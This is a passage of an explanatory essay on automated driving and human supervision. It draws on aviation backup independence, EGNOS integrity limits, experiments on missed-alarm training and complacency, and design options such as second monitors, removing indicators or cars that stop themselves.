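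In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of backup systems in aviation, Downer (2009) explains why engineers value independence so highly. If two components each have a one in 10,000 chance of failing in a given period, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. Engineers can therefore calculate a reliability far higher than any they could demonstrate in a laboratory.

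But the calculation is valid only if failures are independent, and Downer gives several cases in which they weren't. Volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 in 1982. Seven years later, shrapnel from an exploding engine cut all three hydraulic systems on a United Airlines DC-10. In 1996, a guidance computer on the Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software had produced a number too large for it to handle. Control passed to an identical computer, which did the same thing a few milliseconds later.

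A second model can repeat the first one's mistakes. Two networks trained on the same sunny motorways might both classify a dust cloud as an empty road, even if different teams built them. Different kinds of sensor are probably a better safeguard, but they may still share a power supply or the software that combines their readings.

Downer describes one way to measure independence: test both components together and count how often they fail at the same time. For an indicator, this means collecting failures of the automation and counting how many the indicator misses. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is below 1%, a company would need about 300 failures with no misses. In the earlier illustration, the automation failed 100 times in poor visibility for every 100,000 hours of ordinary driving, so collecting 300 such failures would take 300,000 hours. Even then, the result would apply only to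 the conditions tested, and a software update could invalidate it.

### A limit on silent error

Aviation also sets an explicit limit on how often navigation equipment may be dangerously wrong without warning the pilot. The limit has three parts:

- The alert limit is the largest position error that the equipment may have without issuing an alert.
- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the position going out of tolerance and the alert reaching the user.
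- The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the user gets no warning within the time to alert.

The requirements come from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, and the European Union lists them in its EGNOS document. For APV-I, a type of landing approach with vertical guidance, the alert limits are 40 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically. The time to alert is 10 seconds, and the integrity risk must be no more than 2 × 10⁻⁷ (one in five million) in any approach.

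An aircraft in flight can't measure its true position error, so the receiver calculates a protection level, which is a cautious upper estimate of that error. If the horizontal protection level is 25 metres, within the 40-metre alert limit, the approach can continue. If it rises to 45 metres, the service becomes unavailable for that approach, whatever the true error is. A true error of 60 metres with a protection level of 25 metres is dangerous because the equipment would still indicate normal operation. The integrity risk limits how often this can happen.

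A limit like this covers the automation and its indicator together. The car in the earlier example, whose indicator misses 5% of failures, has one silent failure every 2,000 hours. Aircraft en route are allowed one every 10 million hours. To meet that limit, the car's indicator could miss only one failure in 100,000, unless the automation failed less often. Many of the car's failures would be minor, however, so a sensible rule would count only those beyond a stated alert limit, such as a drift of half a metre out of the lane. The aviation limit also applies to "any approach", which seems to rule out offsetting a high risk in bad conditions with a low one in good conditions.

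Some of the aviation figures would not suit a car. EGNOS meets a six-second time to alert, with 5.2 seconds allotted to the system and 0.8 to the user's display, according to Inside GNSS's *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*. A car at 70 mph travels 188 metres in six seconds, so a driver would often need the alert much sooner.

Such strict limits are also hard to verify. Coordinates' *Performance measurement of EGNOS integrity and continuity* calls the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ very difficult to quantify. To be 95% sure by observation alone that a system meets it, engineers would need about 15 million approaches without a silent error, which is 71 years of continuous flying at 150 seconds per approach. They therefore have to rely partly on mathematical models, and for EGNOS they assume that position errors follow a bell curve. Modelling how often a camera overlooks a lorry would be much harder,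 because that depends on the lorry, the light and the training data.

### Training with missed alarms

Supervisors who have seen an alarm fail may be less willing to assume that no alarm means no fault. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested this with 23 engineering students, who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair. The students could also check the system by clicking to display its readings.

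During training, the researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid then missed two of the ten training faults for about half of the students, who received feedback to make sure they noticed, and worked perfectly for the others. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

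| | Only heard that the aid might fail | Also experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute before the first nine faults | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The groups were small, but the difference between them at the first missed alarm was large and statistically significant. This is direct evidence that training can reduce complacency toward an indicator. The difference had almost disappeared by the second miss, most likely because the other participants had learned the same lesson from the first one.

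The benefit did not extend to a new kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. On the first nine faults, both groups had checked on average only about 60% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which participants experienced wrong diagnoses but no missed alarms. They became better at checking diagnoses but did not check the system more while the aid was silent. Training therefore has to cover each kind of failure separately, and instructors can include only the kinds they know about.

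Telling people about failures is easier than staging them, but it may not be enough. DeGuzman and Donmez argue in a 2021 paper, cited in the Department for Transport review, that drivers can't remember every limitation of their car and should instead learn that the system makes mistakes. The students who had only heard that the aid might fail knew this, and most of them still overlooked the first missed alarm.

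It is also unclear how long the benefit of experiencing failures would last. Bahner and colleagues ran the test on the same day as the training, whereas a driver might go seven years between misses. Repeating the training might help, but carmakers would need simulators or test tracks to do it safely.

### Adding an indicator for the indicator

A car could have a second monitor that checks whether the confidence display is working, but that monitor could also fail, and drivers who trusted it too much would be no better off. A third monitor would have the same problem. Engineers face a similar regress with backup systems. Downer explains that the equipment that switches to a backup cannot always have its own backup, because something would then have to manage that one too. He quotes an admission in a 1993 report to the US aviation regulator that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly".

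Despite the regress, each extra monitor can reduce the number of silent failures if it fails for different reasons from the others. The car in the earlier example has one silent failure every 2,000 hours. If a second monitor catches 80% of the indicator's misses, the rate falls to one every 10,000 hours. Designers can stop adding monitors once the rate is below an acceptable limit.

However, drivers may watch the road less with each monitor. Suppose that drivers with only the indicator catch half of the failures it misses, which leaves 0.25 uncaught per 1,000 hours, and that they stop watching altogether when the car gets a second monitor. If that monitor catches 80% of the misses, only 0.1 go uncaught, so the drivers are still safer. But if it shares a camera with the indicator and catches only 40%, 0.3 go uncaught, which is worse than before. More generally, if drivers caught a share *c*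 of the indicator's misses before and catch a share *d* afterwards, the second monitor helps only if the share of misses that it also fails to catch is below

(1 − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

With *c* at a half and *d* at zero, the second monitor has to catch more than half of the indicator's misses.

Some evidence suggests that people relax when something else has already checked the work. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) studied whether people make less effort when they work in a team with a robot. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, participants inspected for about 90 minutes and found fewer defects when they shared the work with a robot, though they believed they were paying just as much attention. The researchers suggest that they were looking without fully taking in what they saw.

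That experiment compared one automated check with none, so it does not show that a second check makes people relax further. The alarm experiment by Onnasch and colleagues is more relevant, because adding a second monitor that catches some of an indicator's misses has much the same effect as making the indicator more reliable. The students with the most reliable alarms watched the gauges least but still overlooked the fewest faults. This result supports adding a monitor if it catches a good share of the misses in the conditions where they do the most harm.

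### Removing the indicator

If drivers rely too much on an indicator, a manufacturer could leave it out. The experiment by Wickens and colleagues gives some support for this, because busy pilots with no alarm caught far more failures than those whose alarm missed some. But the alarms in the experiment by Onnasch and colleagues helped overall, despite missing faults too. Removing an indicator therefore makes most sense where it misses many dangerous failures and people supervise well without it. A manufacturer can also remove it only in those conditions, for example by having it display "cannot assess" in fog, which reassures drivers no more than having no display.

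Without an indicator, something else may have to keep drivers watching. Several studies in the Department for Transport review recommend cameras that track a driver's eyes and head. Steering-wheel sensors had only limited success in detecting whether drivers were engaged. A camera can prompt a driver to look up even when the car has detected no problem. However, the Swedish test-track crashes showed that keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not ensure that they will act.

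### Stopping without human rescue

Seppelt and Victor, of Touchstone Evaluations and Volvo Cars, describe the more radical option of advising against developing Level 3 automation. Cars would instead offer two modes. In shared driving, drivers would understand that they were responsible and in control. In delegated driving, nobody would expect them to act as a fallback. They would not need a takeover request, because the car would have to stop itself safely if it could not continue.

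This removes complacency toward the indicator by removing the supervisor, but the car still has to detect its own failures. If its sensors miss a stationary lorry, the car will not brake for it, and there is no supervisor who might brake instead. The requirements for independent sensors and a limit on silent error therefore become stricter. False alarms also become more serious, because a needless stop on a motorway could cause a crash, whereas a driver might tolerate a needless chime every 12 hours.

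A car can also slow down, rather than stop, to reduce its need for the driver to intervene. The Department for Transport's review describes a simulator study that recommends slowing down or changing lanes when a driver's performance declines. A car that cannot assess its surroundings could also slow down. Halving its speed would cut its braking distance by three-quarters, giving a driver who looks up late a better chance of avoiding a collision. The car would have to slow gradually, though, because drivers behind it in fog might not see it in time.
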